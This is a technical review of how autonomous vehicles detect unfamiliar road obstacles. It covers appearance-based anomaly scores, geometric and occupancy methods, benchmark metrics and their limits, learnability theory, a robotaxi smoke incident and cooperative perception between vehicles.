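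Maximum logit and energy usually give similar answers. With K classes, their magnitudes differ by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 2.9 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. Both rely on familiar objects producing large logits. This is reasonable because training lowers the energy of the training examples, but it fails when an unfamiliar object looks like a known class. A horsebox may get a high "truck" logit, which is fairly harmless, but a grey mattress may get a high "road" logit, which can be dangerous. A familiar object, such as a cyclist at dusk, may also get low logits for every class and cause a false alarm. Both scores are still partly affected by the problem with ReLU networks, because the largest logit can keep growing far from the training data.

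These scores require almost no computation, and researchers still use them as a baseline. They don't help when an object detector draws no box around an obstacle, because there is then no detection to score.

### Training with artificial outliers

An alternative is to train the network to respond differently to unfamiliar objects by including some in its training. Liu and colleagues did this by adding two penalties to the usual training objective. One applies when a familiar example has an energy above a chosen limit, and the other when an unfamiliar example has an energy below a second, higher limit. Each penalty is the square of the difference between the energy and the limit. If the limit for unfamiliar examples is −4 and one of them, a picture of a sheep, has an energy of −7, the penalty is 3², or 9, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

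For street scenes, researchers first cut objects out of general photo collections and pasted them onto images of roads. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that pasted objects often have the wrong lighting and orientation, so a network can learn to detect the pasting instead of the object. Their group placed 3D models in a driving simulator, which lit them correctly.

Image generators have since made the forgeries much better. Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them into real street photographs, either on empty road or in place of an existing object. Sometimes the generator failed. For example, it might paint another car when asked to replace a car with a penguin, and a detector trained on that picture would learn that cars are unknown objects. The team therefore used a second network, Grounding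 DINO, to look for a penguin and a car in the picture. If it found a penguin, it drew a tighter box around it. If it found a car, the team restored the original picture, and if it found neither, they discarded the box.

The team then retrained ordinary detectors with one extra class for everything unfamiliar. The detector learns to draw a box around an outlier as it would around a car, which directly addresses silent misses. On one set of real road obstacles, a detector trained this way found 474 of 557. The same type of detector trained without the artificial outliers found 142, even when a box with any label counted as a detection. False alarms rose from 144 to 471.

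The method assumes that the artificial outliers resemble real ones closely enough. The generated objects included household items and animals, so a sofa may no longer be a fair test of whether the detector can find unfamiliar objects. A harder test is whether a detector trained on penguins and furniture will draw a box around a broken concrete pipe. Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate boxes and labels mattered more than the number of outliers or what they depicted, which suggests that some of the learning carries over to other kinds of object. But their detectors did worse on web photographs with different viewpoints and dense groups of animals, such as a flock of sheep, because the training images had at most three outliers each.

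### Regions that match no known class

Scoring each pixel separately is unreliable at the edges of objects. A pixel on the outline of an ordinary car is part car and part road, so its scores look much like those of an unfamiliar object. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues attributed many false alarms to this in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) and scored whole regions instead.

Their work and most of what followed builds on networks such as Mask2Former, which proposes a fixed number of regions, typically 100. Each region consists of a mask, which records how strongly every pixel belongs to it, and a set of class probabilities. A score called "rejected by all", or RbA, uses both. As *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (2024) sets it out, the support for class k at pixel x is

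L_k(x) = P₁(k)M₁(x) + P₂(k)M₂(x) + … + P_N(k)M_N(x),

where M_n(x) is the strength of mask n at that pixel and P_n(k) is the probability that mask n shows class k. RbA limits the size of each L_k with a squashing function, adds them up over the known classes and puts a minus sign in front. Suppose a pixel on a car belongs with strength 0.95 to a mask that is 98 per cent "car". Its support is about 0.93. A pixel on the sofa might belong with strength 0.10 to the road mask and 0.15 to a vague mask that is 60 per cent "car", for a total support of about 0.19. Mask strengths, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to add up to one, so a pixel can belong to nothing in particular.

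The method depends on the network leaving unfamiliar objects out of its confident masks. If the road mask confidently covers a grey mattress, the score won't flag it. Normal surfaces that no mask covers well cause false alarms. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) reduces these by ignoring everything outside the road. It fills any gaps in the area the network labelled as road, because an obstacle can leave a hole there and would otherwise be ignored too.

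Some versions need no additional training. *Maskomaly* (2023) detects anomalies using the masks that an existing network produces. Yan and Elger (2026) explain in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* that part of its score comes from masks 31, 32, 49 and 83, which happened to respond to odd objects. Yan and Elger's own method relies on mask 20, which happened to follow the road. These mask numbers are specific to one trained network, so an engineer who retrained it would probably have to search for the useful masks again.

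### Comparing the scene with a predicted normal one

Another family of methods generates an image of the scene without unexpected objects and compares it with the camera image. In one version, one network labels each pixel, a second generates a street scene from the labels alone, and a third looks for differences between that scene and the camera image. If the first network labels a sofa "road", the second generates asphalt there, and the mismatch reveals the mistake. A more limited version, JSR-Net, reconstructs only the drivable surface.

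Reconstruction methods depend on unfamiliar things being harder to reconstruct than normal ones. A generator that is too good may reproduce the sofa faithfully, so the system misses it, while a fresh patch of asphalt or a reflection in a puddle may look like an obstacle because the generator rendered it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that reconstruction works well for brain scans and factory products, which vary little, and expected it to work less well for street scenes, where layout and lighting vary so much. Yan and Elger add that the methods tend to be slow. More recent work has mostly turned to masks and large pretrained networks. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) report that a system that does not use reconstruction outperformed JSR-Net and another reconstruction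 method.

### Comparing images with descriptions

Image-language models can compare part of a picture with any phrase. CLIP, the best known, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to give matching images and texts similar numerical representations. Developers do not need to fix the list of classes in advance, and such a large training set certainly includes sofas.

Yan and Elger use CLIP to check candidate obstacles that a mask-based method has found. Their software fills in the outline of the road mask and treats any gap inside the outline as a candidate. It then crops the gap out of the image and compares the crop with a phrase for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". It can also add open descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". If a known class scores more than 80 per cent, the software dismisses the candidate.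 Otherwise, it reports an anomaly.

Those percentages come from a softmax over the phrases, so the problem with the three-class network can return. If the list contains only the 19 known classes, their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, and a sofa that resembles a car slightly more than any other class may be classified as a car. The open descriptions help because they can receive some of that probability, although "unexpected object" is vague and few captions on the internet use it for furniture on a motorway.

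Detectors that search a whole image for whatever a text prompt names have a related weakness. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, their output depends on the prompt, and nobody can name an unknown object in advance. Even the right word doesn't guarantee a useful position. In *DDStereo*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a text-guided detector the correct names of the test objects, but its 3D boxes were still far less accurate than those of their own system, which needs no prompt. Researchers are also building language into the segmentation step. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025), for example, applies a mask-producing relative of CLIP to road scenes.

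### Detecting a solid shape without naming it

Geometric detection can find an object the vehicle was not trained to recognise because it relies on the object's height above the road. The software collects distance measurements, works out where the road surface is, and flags anything that sticks up from it, such as a sofa 80 centimetres high.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A stereo camera estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the images from its two lenses, since near objects shift more than distant ones. Radar times radio echoes, but its lower resolution makes a low stationary object harder to distinguish from the road around it.

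*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a ground robot whose software models how far away the floor should be for each row of the image. It flags points whose depth differs from that model by more than 5 centimetres plus an allowance for measurement noise. It then discards anything that is less than 3 centimetres wide or high, covers fewer than 140 pixels, or doesn't last for two consecutive frames. Each rule removes false alarms but also causes the robot to miss some real objects. A plank lying flat may not differ enough in depth to be flagged, and a taut wire is too thin to pass the size test.

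All of this is harder at a distance. If a lidar's laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. At 100 metres, two or three rows of pulses still hit the sofa, but a 15-centimetre piece of exhaust pipe may fall between rows. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 100 metres in 3.3 seconds and 20 metres in 0.65 seconds. Stereo cameras also become less accurate with distance. With lenses half a metre apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object shifts between the two images by 50 pixels at 20 metres and by 10 pixels at 100 metres. A one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by about 40 centimetres at 20 metres and about 11 metres at 100 metres.

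Detection also depends on the surface material. A very dark surface may absorb most of a lidar pulse, glass lets it through, and a wet or polished surface can reflect it away from the sensor. Stereo matching works poorly on blank surfaces because they have no detail to match. Flooding is hard to detect from geometry because the water is as level as a good road, so the system needs to identify the surface as well as test its height.

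Geometric detection also produces false alarms. Steam and spray can reflect laser pulses. Software that assumes a flat road can classify a steep ramp as a wall, and height alone does not distinguish a plastic bag from a rock.

### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid turns these measurements into a map that a planner can use. It divides the space around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the idea in the 1980s for robots with sonar. When a lidar pulse bounces back from a cell, the software raises that cell's probability and lowers the probability of every cell the pulse crossed on the way. Cells behind the reflecting surface stay unknown, so the grid distinguishes free space from space that no sensor has measured.

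If the software works with odds, each update is a single multiplication. Suppose a reflection is 7/3 times as likely from a filled cell as from an empty one. Each reflection then multiplies the odds that the cell is filled by 7/3. If the odds start even, one reflection raises the probability to 70 per cent, a second to 84 per cent and a third to 93 per cent. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but dirt on the sensor can cause the same false reflection every time.

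The sofa appears in the grid as a block of filled cells with no label. The planner can steer around the block, but the grid doesn't show whether the object might move or how hard it is.

### When the geometry is learned too

The grid described so far doesn't depend on training data, because each filled cell comes from a physical measurement. Many recent systems instead use learned occupancy, in which a network predicts from camera images which cells are filled, including those at the back of an object that no camera can see. These predictions depend on the shapes in the training data. The network can fill in the far side of a car because it was trained on thousands of cars, but an unfamiliar shape may come out too small, in the wrong place, or merged with the road surface.

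Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, explain that unfamiliar objects are hard to recognise in 3D data because scans are sparse and incomplete, and even a familiar object gives a very different set of points when scanned from another angle or distance. Researchers have begun to build detectors of unfamiliar objects into learned occupancy models, with methods such as OccOoD and ProOOD, which suggests that they don't regard a learned occupancy grid as safe for every shape.

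Mu and colleagues provide some evidence on how far learned geometry depends on its training. Their system, DDStereo, has two branches. One uses the shifts between stereo images to estimate the probability that an object of any kind is present, and the other classifies known objects by appearance. The anomaly score is the first probability minus the highest known-class probability. To use invented numbers, a sofa with an object probability of 0.90 and a highest known-class probability of 0.10 scores 0.80, while a car with 0.95 and 0.93 scores 0.02. The researchers trained the system on 47 categories and tested whether it could find objects from 58 new ones.

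When the team cut DDStereo's supplementary synthetic images to 400, a tenth of the original number, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on unfamiliar objects, compared with 5 for pedestrians and 2 for cyclists. The larger drop for unfamiliar objects suggests that DDStereo needs training on a variety of shapes before it can locate new ones. It is also sensitive to the camera setup. In a trial on real images from different cameras, it detected a number of unknown obstacles but missed a white one and mistook a roadside bin for a hazard.

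### Combining appearance and geometry

A vehicle can use appearance to detect a flat spill that has no height, and geometry to detect a grey sofa that looks like road. The benefit of using both depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose each method misses 10 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clear scenes, and their errors are independent. If the car responds when either method detects something, it misses 1 per cent of obstacles but has false alarms in almost 10 per cent of clear scenes. If it responds only when both do, false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent but misses rise to 19 per cent. Real errors overlap, because a small, dark, distant object is hard for both methods to detect, so neither rule will do quite as well as these figures suggest.

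Varghese and colleagues' system works from ordinary camera images and requires agreement between two large pretrained networks, neither of which is retrained. The first is SAM 2, which outlines whatever region a user points to. The software marks three points low in the image as road and two points near the top as not road, and draws a box over the bottom 70 per cent. SAM 2 returns a road logit ℓ for every pixel, and the anomaly score is 1 − σ(ℓ), where the sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A road logit of 5 gives a score of 0.007 and a logit of −3 gives 0.95. SAM 2 only has to separate road from everything else, so an obstacle such as a sofa needs no label of its own.

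The software joins high-scoring pixels within the road area into candidates. It drops candidates under 200 pixels, as well as larger ones that touch the bottom of the image, because these larger ones are usually the car's own bonnet. The second network, Depth Anything V2, estimates depth from the single image. For each remaining candidate, the software compares the median depth inside it with the median depth in a narrow ring of road around it. If the two differ by less than a thousandth of the image's depth range, the software discards the candidate as a manhole cover, painted line or shadow. This check helped a great deal on one set of videos with many false alarms, but hardly at all on another set where the earlier steps had already worked well.

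Because the depth check can only remove candidates, it can't recover a sofa that SAM 2 has labelled as road, and it may discard a flat hazard that the appearance score found. Varghese and colleagues argue that flat objects are usually less dangerous than protruding ones. This is probably true of most debris, but floodwater is also flat, and a Waymo car drove into a flood. If a sofa is right in front of the bonnet, one of the three road points may land on it, so that SAM 2 outlines the sofa as part of the road, and the rule for removing the bonnet may delete whatever is left. The depths are also estimated from the same image rather than measured, so glare or fog can degrade both halves of the system at once.

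*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) starts from 3D lidar data and uses camera images to adjust the result. An existing network called LIDO represents each lidar point as a vector of 96 numbers and scores the point by how poorly that vector fits the known classes. ReinSeg divides the ground into 25-centimetre squares. For each square that contains lidar points, it retrieves the most relevant parts of eight camera images and uses them to correct the points' vectors before LIDO scores the points. It limits the length of each correction to 10 per cent of the original vector's length, so that a bad image can't override the lidar data. Without this limit, accuracy fell well below that of lidar alone.

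Average precision, which measures how consistently a system ranks hazard points above normal ones, rose from 27.5 per cent for LIDO to 35.7 per cent. The camera images account for only 2.7 points of that gain. Adapting the lidar network to the new data raised average precision to 30.0 per cent, and adding the correction step without any images raised it to 33.0 per cent. These gains without images help to explain why the system still did better than LIDO when the team blacked out all eight cameras.

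ReinSeg scores only the points that the lidar has measured. If a glossy black sofa reflects no pulse back to the sensor, the system has no points on the sofa to score, even if all eight cameras have a clear view of it. The tests covered distances only up to 50 metres.

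## How reliable is the detection of unknown objects?

A developer deciding whether to put one of these detectors in a car needs to know how many obstacles it will miss and how often it will make the car brake unnecessarily. Published results rarely include either number, because most tests count pixels or lidar points instead of obstacles.

### Scores for pixels and scores for objects

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, and testers compare those scores with hand-drawn outlines of the obstacles. To calculate average precision (AP), they sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest. At each obstacle pixel in the list, they calculate the precision, the share of pixels up to that point that belong to an obstacle. AP is the average of these values. If an image has only two obstacle pixels and they rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and AP is 83 per cent. A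 detector that scored pixels at random would have an AP roughly equal to the share of all pixels that belong to obstacles, which is often below 1 per cent, so an AP of 30 per cent can be a good result.

The false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 per cent of obstacle pixels. A lower rate is better. Many papers also report AUROC, the chance that a random obstacle pixel scores higher than a random normal one.

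A detector can do very well on all of these and still miss an obstacle. Suppose a photograph of a million pixels shows a nearby sofa that covers 9,700 pixels and a distant brick that covers 300. The detector scores every sofa pixel above everything else but can't distinguish the brick from the road. Since 97 per cent of the obstacle pixels rank above every road pixel, its AP is about 97 per cent and its FPR95 is zero, even though it has missed one of the two obstacles.

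Object-level scores count each obstacle once, whatever its size. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, count an obstacle as found if the detected region and the true one overlap by more than half of their combined area. They then calculate

recall quality = found / (found + missed)

recognition quality = found / (found + ½ false + ½ missed),

where "false" is the number of detected objects that don't exist. The detector in the example has a recall quality of 50 per cent. The overlap rule is strict, since a detector that outlined only the seat of an armchair would get no credit, even though that might be enough to make a car brake.

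### What the tests contain

Lost and Found (2016), the oldest of the main tests, contains stereo camera footage of 42 types of small object placed on real roads, but its test images come from only five streets. Fishyscapes reuses 275 of these images and adds 1,000 Cityscapes images with objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan combines web photographs of strange objects with images of obstacles staged on the road. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) object in *AD4AD* that every image in both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan contains an anomaly, so the test can't be used to measure how often a detector raises an alarm on a clear road.

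Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset for lidar. They recorded 70 sequences containing obstacles, using a 128-beam sensor and eight cameras. For 68 of them, the team placed objects on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to warn of traffic. The other two show objects the team came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. They chose objects that don't appear in the training data, and they keep 51 sequences as a hidden test set for which other researchers can submit results.

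Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) assembled four video tests in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* because a car's camera records a continuous stream. Two are German (Lost and Found and SOS), one is Indian (LidarSOD) and one is Chinese (AsRO). AsRO has 12,480 frames, and its obstacles are traffic cones, road poles, tricycles and dustbins.

AD4AD compares eight detectors on AnoVox, an existing synthetic test. The version that Genilotti and colleagues used has 1,850 frames from ten scenes in a driving simulator. About 15 per cent of the frames contain an anomaly, and the rest show clear simulated roads.

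### The best recent results

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) achieved the best result on STU in a comparison published in April 2026, in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector, trained partly on bumps they had artificially raised from the road surface, had an AP of 61.3 per cent and an FPR95 of 3.3 per cent on the hidden test set. The best older method in their table, a group of three networks, had an AP of 5.2 per cent. The table omits the same team's earlier method, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which they also tested on STU, so the latest advance may be smaller than the table suggests.

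The object scores are much less impressive. The new detector found 25.6 per cent of the objects, while the simple maximum-logit score, with an AP below 1 per cent, found 26.1 per cent. The two quality formulas imply that, for every 100 real objects, the new detector reported about 38 that didn't exist, and maximum logit reported about 2,300. The new detector therefore reported far fewer false objects, but by this count it still missed about three real objects in four. It may have detected some of those but outlined them badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its outlines are imprecise, because it had no labelled unknown objects to learn from.

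Even a low FPR95 can mean many false positives. A scan in STU has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an obstacle. If an obstacle has 30 points, a threshold that detects 95 per cent of them finds about 29, but it also flags about 3,300 normal points, or 3.3 per cent of the scan.

The detector found 50.5 per cent of the objects in the 19 sequences that the researchers could use to check their design choices, about twice the share it found in the hidden set, although the same sensor recorded both. A developer should probably expect at least as large a drop in a new city.

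None of these scores covers long distances. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled obstacles up to 150 metres away but score only those within 50 metres that reflect at least five laser pulses, partly because one of their main training sets has no labels beyond 50 metres. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. An object that returns 200 points at 10 metres returns about 8 at 50 metres and 2 at 100 metres, which would be too few to count even without the 50-metre limit. Braking from 110 km/h at a firm 7 metres per second squared takes about 67 metres, so the test leaves out the distances that matter most on a motorway.

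In Rai and colleagues' video results, how reliably cameras detect unknown objects depends heavily on the scene and the measure. Their best detector, CC-SAM2, adapts the segmentation network SAM 2 and takes two consecutive frames at a time. They trained it on German street video. A random detector's average precision (AP) would equal the share of obstacle pixels given below.

| Test set | Obstacle pixels | AP | FPR95 | Object F1 |
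|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS (Germany) | 0.89% | 79.2% | 3.7% | 28.1% |
| Lost and Found (Germany) | 0.73% | 57.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| LidarSOD (India) | 0.39% | 14.0% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| AsRO (China) | 0.02% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |

Object F1 balances misses against false objects in the same way as recognition quality. False alarms rose sharply on the Indian roads, which Rai and colleagues attribute to different traffic and street layouts. They noticed even more at night. FPR95 on the Chinese roads was about as low as on the German ones, so a change of country doesn't always increase false alarms. AP on the Chinese roads was very low, mainly because obstacles fill so little of the picture. AUROC can be misleading, as on AsRO, where CC-SAM2 had an AUROC of 98.8 per cent but an object F1 of half a per cent.

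The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On Lost and Found, EAM, an older single-image method, had a poor FPR95 of 93.3 per cent, but its object F1 was 46.7 per cent, more than three times that of CC-SAM2. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95 per cent of obstacle pixels, so it rises sharply if the detector gives slightly more than 5 per cent of those pixels scores typical of ordinary road, however well it does on the rest.

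In AD4AD, several methods were almost perfect at deciding whether a frame contained an anomaly but much worse at locating it. PatchCore, a method from factory inspection, had a frame-level AUROC of 99 per cent but a pixel AP of only 2 to 9 per cent, depending on the underlying network. A planner needs an obstacle's location to steer around it. The best all-round method, Dinomaly, reached a pixel AP of 66 per cent, but it tended to miss tiny or distant objects and sometimes marked the wrong area on curves.

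### One real hazard in a hundred hours

Test sets contain far more obstacles than ordinary driving does, which makes false alarms look less serious than they are. Suppose a car processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and its detector raises one false alarm per thousand frames. The car then gets 36 false alarms an hour. If it meets one real hazard every hundred hours, it gets 3,600 false alarms per hazard, so only 1 in 3,601 alarms is real even if the detector never misses anything.

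The best results in AD4AD seem to imply an error rate higher than one in a thousand frames. Dinomaly's F1 for classifying whole frames was 0.94. If its precision and recall were both 94 per cent, it would have raised a false alarm in about 1 per cent of the clear frames. At ten frames a second, that is around 375 false alarms an hour. Genilotti and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test frames, so performance on new frames would probably be somewhat worse.

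A developer can raise the threshold to cut false alarms, but the detector will then miss more obstacles. To average one false alarm per real hazard in this example, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 3.6 million frames. The existing tests are much too small to verify that. At ten frames a second, the 12,480 frames of AsRO amount to 21 minutes of driving. Even if those frames contained no obstacles and a detector raised no false alarms, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000 frames, or nearly nine an hour.

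The effect of 36 alarms an hour depends on how the car responds. Slowing slightly each time would annoy passengers, while braking hard each time would put the traffic behind at risk.

### Waiting for several frames

The usual remedy is to ignore an alarm unless it lasts for several consecutive frames. If errors were independent, the chance of false alarms in three successive frames would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and a rule requiring three frames would let through about one false alarm every 28,000 hours.

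Errors in successive frames are not independent, because their cause usually persists. A puddle that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably still look like one in the next, a tenth of a second later. Suppose false alarms still affect one frame in a thousand, but each has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36 false frames an hour then form 3.6 episodes of ten frames on average. The probability that an episode lasts at least three frames is 0.9², or 81 per cent, so the rule still lets through 2.9 episodes an hour. That is about 290 false alarms for each real hazard, far fewer than 3,600 but far more than independent errors would produce.

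Waiting also lengthens the stopping distance. Two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 6 metres. A car that would have stopped just short of the sofa when braking at 7 metres per second squared would instead hit it at about 33 km/h.

The delay is much longer for obstacles that the detector finds only intermittently. If it detects a small, distant object in half of the frames, independently each time, it takes 14 frames on average to get three detections in a row. That is 1.4 seconds, in which a vehicle at 110 km/h travels 43 metres. Requiring any three detections in five frames instead would raise the chance of confirming the object within the first half-second from 25 to 50 per cent, but it would also let through more false alarms.

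A network can instead take several frames as input and learn to combine them. Rai and colleagues tried this with CC-SAM2 on SOS. Going from two frames to four reduced FPR95 from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent but also cut AP from 65 to 43 per cent, and with eight frames AP fell to 17 per cent. The frames were about a third of a second apart, so eight covered more than two seconds, during which a moving car's view changes a lot. The team suspects that more closely spaced frames would help but didn't test this.

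### Can a detector learn to recognise anything unknown?

More training data should improve many of these scores, but there is a limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unknown input from known examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC.

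In their setting, the algorithm trains on examples of known classes only. It then faces a mixture in which some share α of the inputs comes from unknown classes, and nobody tells it what α is. They call the problem learnable if

E[R_D(A(S)) − lowest possible R_D] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Here S is a set of n training examples, A(S) is the detector the algorithm produces from them, and R_D is a detector's average error in situation D. The lowest possible error is the lowest average error any detector of the chosen type could achieve. The same ε(n) must apply to every situation considered.

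In the first impossibility theorem, known and unknown inputs can look alike. Suppose plain grey patches make up 10 per cent of the known inputs, because asphalt is grey, and 50 per cent of the unknown ones, because the obstacles include grey mattresses. Let α be the share of all inputs that are unknown, and suppose the detector classifies everything except grey patches correctly. Its error is 0.10 × (1 − α) if it flags grey patches and 0.50 × α if it accepts them. Accepting them is better when α is 10 per cent (5 per cent error against 9), but flagging them is better when α is 50 per cent (5 per cent against 25). The training images contain no unknown objects, so they provide no information about α, and adding more of them wouldn't help the algorithm choose.

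Fang and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, the problem remains even if known and unknown inputs never look exactly alike. First, for any given input, some detector of the chosen type flags it as unknown. Second, there is no upper limit on how many different inputs such a detector can accept as known. Third, the detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet this last condition. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works. It doesn't do so here, because unknown objects could fall into any gap between the training examples, and a detector of limited flexibility can't exclude every gap.

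For standard fully connected networks, detection in this second setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has about seven million digits. With a single known class, another of the theorems requires a type of detector that can represent almost every way of dividing those images into known and unknown, which no network that fits in a car could do.

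The theorems still allow for detection in many cases. Detection is learnable for a limited set of known distributions if one detector can be close to optimal for the known inputs and all the relevant unknown ones at once. Fang and colleagues say their theory supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. A red sofa on an empty motorway may be such a case, but a grey mattress on grey asphalt probably isn't. The researchers conclude that developers should design different detectors for different conditions and not expect one to work everywhere.

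The theorems still apply to a detector trained with artificial outliers, because they cover algorithms that always add the same outliers to their training images. Artificial outliers can make the detector better at finding obstacles that resemble them, which may be most of the obstacles that a car meets. The theorems can't be used to predict how often a particular detector will fail on a particular road.

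In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. Several of its negative results become positive when they relax the requirement that one learning rate must cover every situation, so that some situations may need far more data than others. However, a developer who doesn't know which situation applies may not know how much data is enough.

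### Smoke and late detections

All of these tests are about objects, but some hazards aren't solid. STU, for example, has no scans of smoke, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't show that a detector can handle smoke. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, surveyed 78 datasets and classified what a driver needs to notice. Besides obstacles, their list of anomalies includes bad weather, poor light, damaged road surfaces and events such as accidents. They found that the datasets cover these subjects very unevenly.

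On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, and the firefighters then put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles that had the software, released an update on 15 July, and strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires.

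Zoox said it had found no other such event. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car-safety official had warned companies a week earlier about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

The filing describes the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke". The field for a technical cause is blank, so it is unclear whether the software missed the smoke or detected it but did not respond. The difference matters for testing because the Waymo car that drove into a flood in April had detected the water first, and a test of detection alone would have counted that as a success.

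The car's hard braking suggests that it detected something, but too late to stay out of the scene. Most standard scores don't account for timing. Suppose an obstacle becomes visible 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h, and the car captures 33 frames before reaching it. One detector finds the obstacle in the first 20 frames and then loses it, while another finds it only in the last 20. Both have the same recall, but the first warns the car at 100 metres and the second at 61, which is too late to stop. The second detector would get a higher pixel score, because an obstacle fills far more of the image when the car is about to hit it.

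## Does pooling observations help vehicles find unknown objects?

A car travelling at 110 km/h that detects a sofa on the road from only 40 metres away is too close to stop, but it may be able to warn the car behind in time. Another vehicle can contribute a view that the approaching car lacks, or correctly interpret something that the approaching car sees but misinterprets. An extra view does little good, however, if no car's software can tell the sofa from the road. Researchers have often tested the value of extra views, but they have much less evidence on whether pooling helps vehicles recognise unfamiliar objects.

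Blocked views are common. *AutoCast* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, something blocks the view of 53 per cent of the labelled pedestrians and 59 per cent of the vehicles. More viewpoints reduce this problem, but they can't raise the detection rate above the share of objects that the software can recognise. Suppose each car independently has a 50 per cent chance of having an unexpected object, such as a sofa, in view, and every car's software recognises the same one in five of these objects. One car then reports 10 per cent of them. Two cars have a 75 per cent chance that at least one has a view, so together they report 15 per cent. No number of cars can report more than 20 per cent.

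### Sharing raw data

Engineers can merge observations at an early, intermediate or late stage of the recognition software. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines early fusion as a method in which the receiving car combines other cars' raw sensor data with its own and runs its detector on the result.

Sharing raw sensor data probably suits unfamiliar objects best, because no network has interpreted the data before the car sends it. If a lidar gets 200 reflections from a sofa at 10 metres, it gets about 50 at 20 metres and about 6 at 60 metres. A following car 60 metres from the sofa that receives data from a lead car 20 metres from it therefore has about 56 points instead of 6, possibly from two sides of the sofa. An occupancy grid can use all of them without a label, but a detector limited to a fixed list of classes may still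 treat them all as background.

Sharing raw lidar data takes a lot of bandwidth. Qiu and colleagues simulated a lidar that measures 2.2 million points a second and allowed 38.4 kilobits for an object of 200 points, or 192 bits a point. At that rate, one car's full stream takes about 420 megabits a second, but the direct radio links they considered carry around 10.

The AutoCast system sends only the points that belong to separate objects. Ten times a second, each car broadcasts its planned path and a list of the objects it has found. The list records which other cars can see each object and whose path it affects. A scheduler then gives priority to objects that matter to a car that can't see them. In each tenth of a second, the system can send the points for about 25 nearby vehicles, or for hundreds of smaller or more distant objects.

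Sending only the extracted objects saves data, but if the extraction software mistakes the sofa for part of the road, the lead car never sends the 50 points that would have helped the follower detect it.

### Sharing learned features

In intermediate fusion, each car runs the first part of its network and sends the resulting features, numbers that summarise each patch of the scene. The receiving car aligns these patches with its own, merges them and completes the detection. In *UECP*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider this the best balance between bandwidth and accuracy if the cars compress the features.

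A grid of features that covers 100 by 100 metres in 40-centimetre cells has 62,500 cells. If each cell holds 64 numbers of 16 bits, a plausible size, one grid is 64 megabits. Sending ten grids a second takes 640 megabits a second, which is more than the raw lidar stream. To fit one car's features into 10 megabits a second, the software has to compress them by over 98 per cent.

Which details survive depends on how developers trained the network. Training it to find cars doesn't teach it to preserve the difference between grey upholstery and asphalt. Some systems, such as Where2comm, save bandwidth by sending only the patches that seem most important. If the network treats a sofa as background, the system may not send the patches that show it, and the receiving car can't reconstruct the sofa without them.

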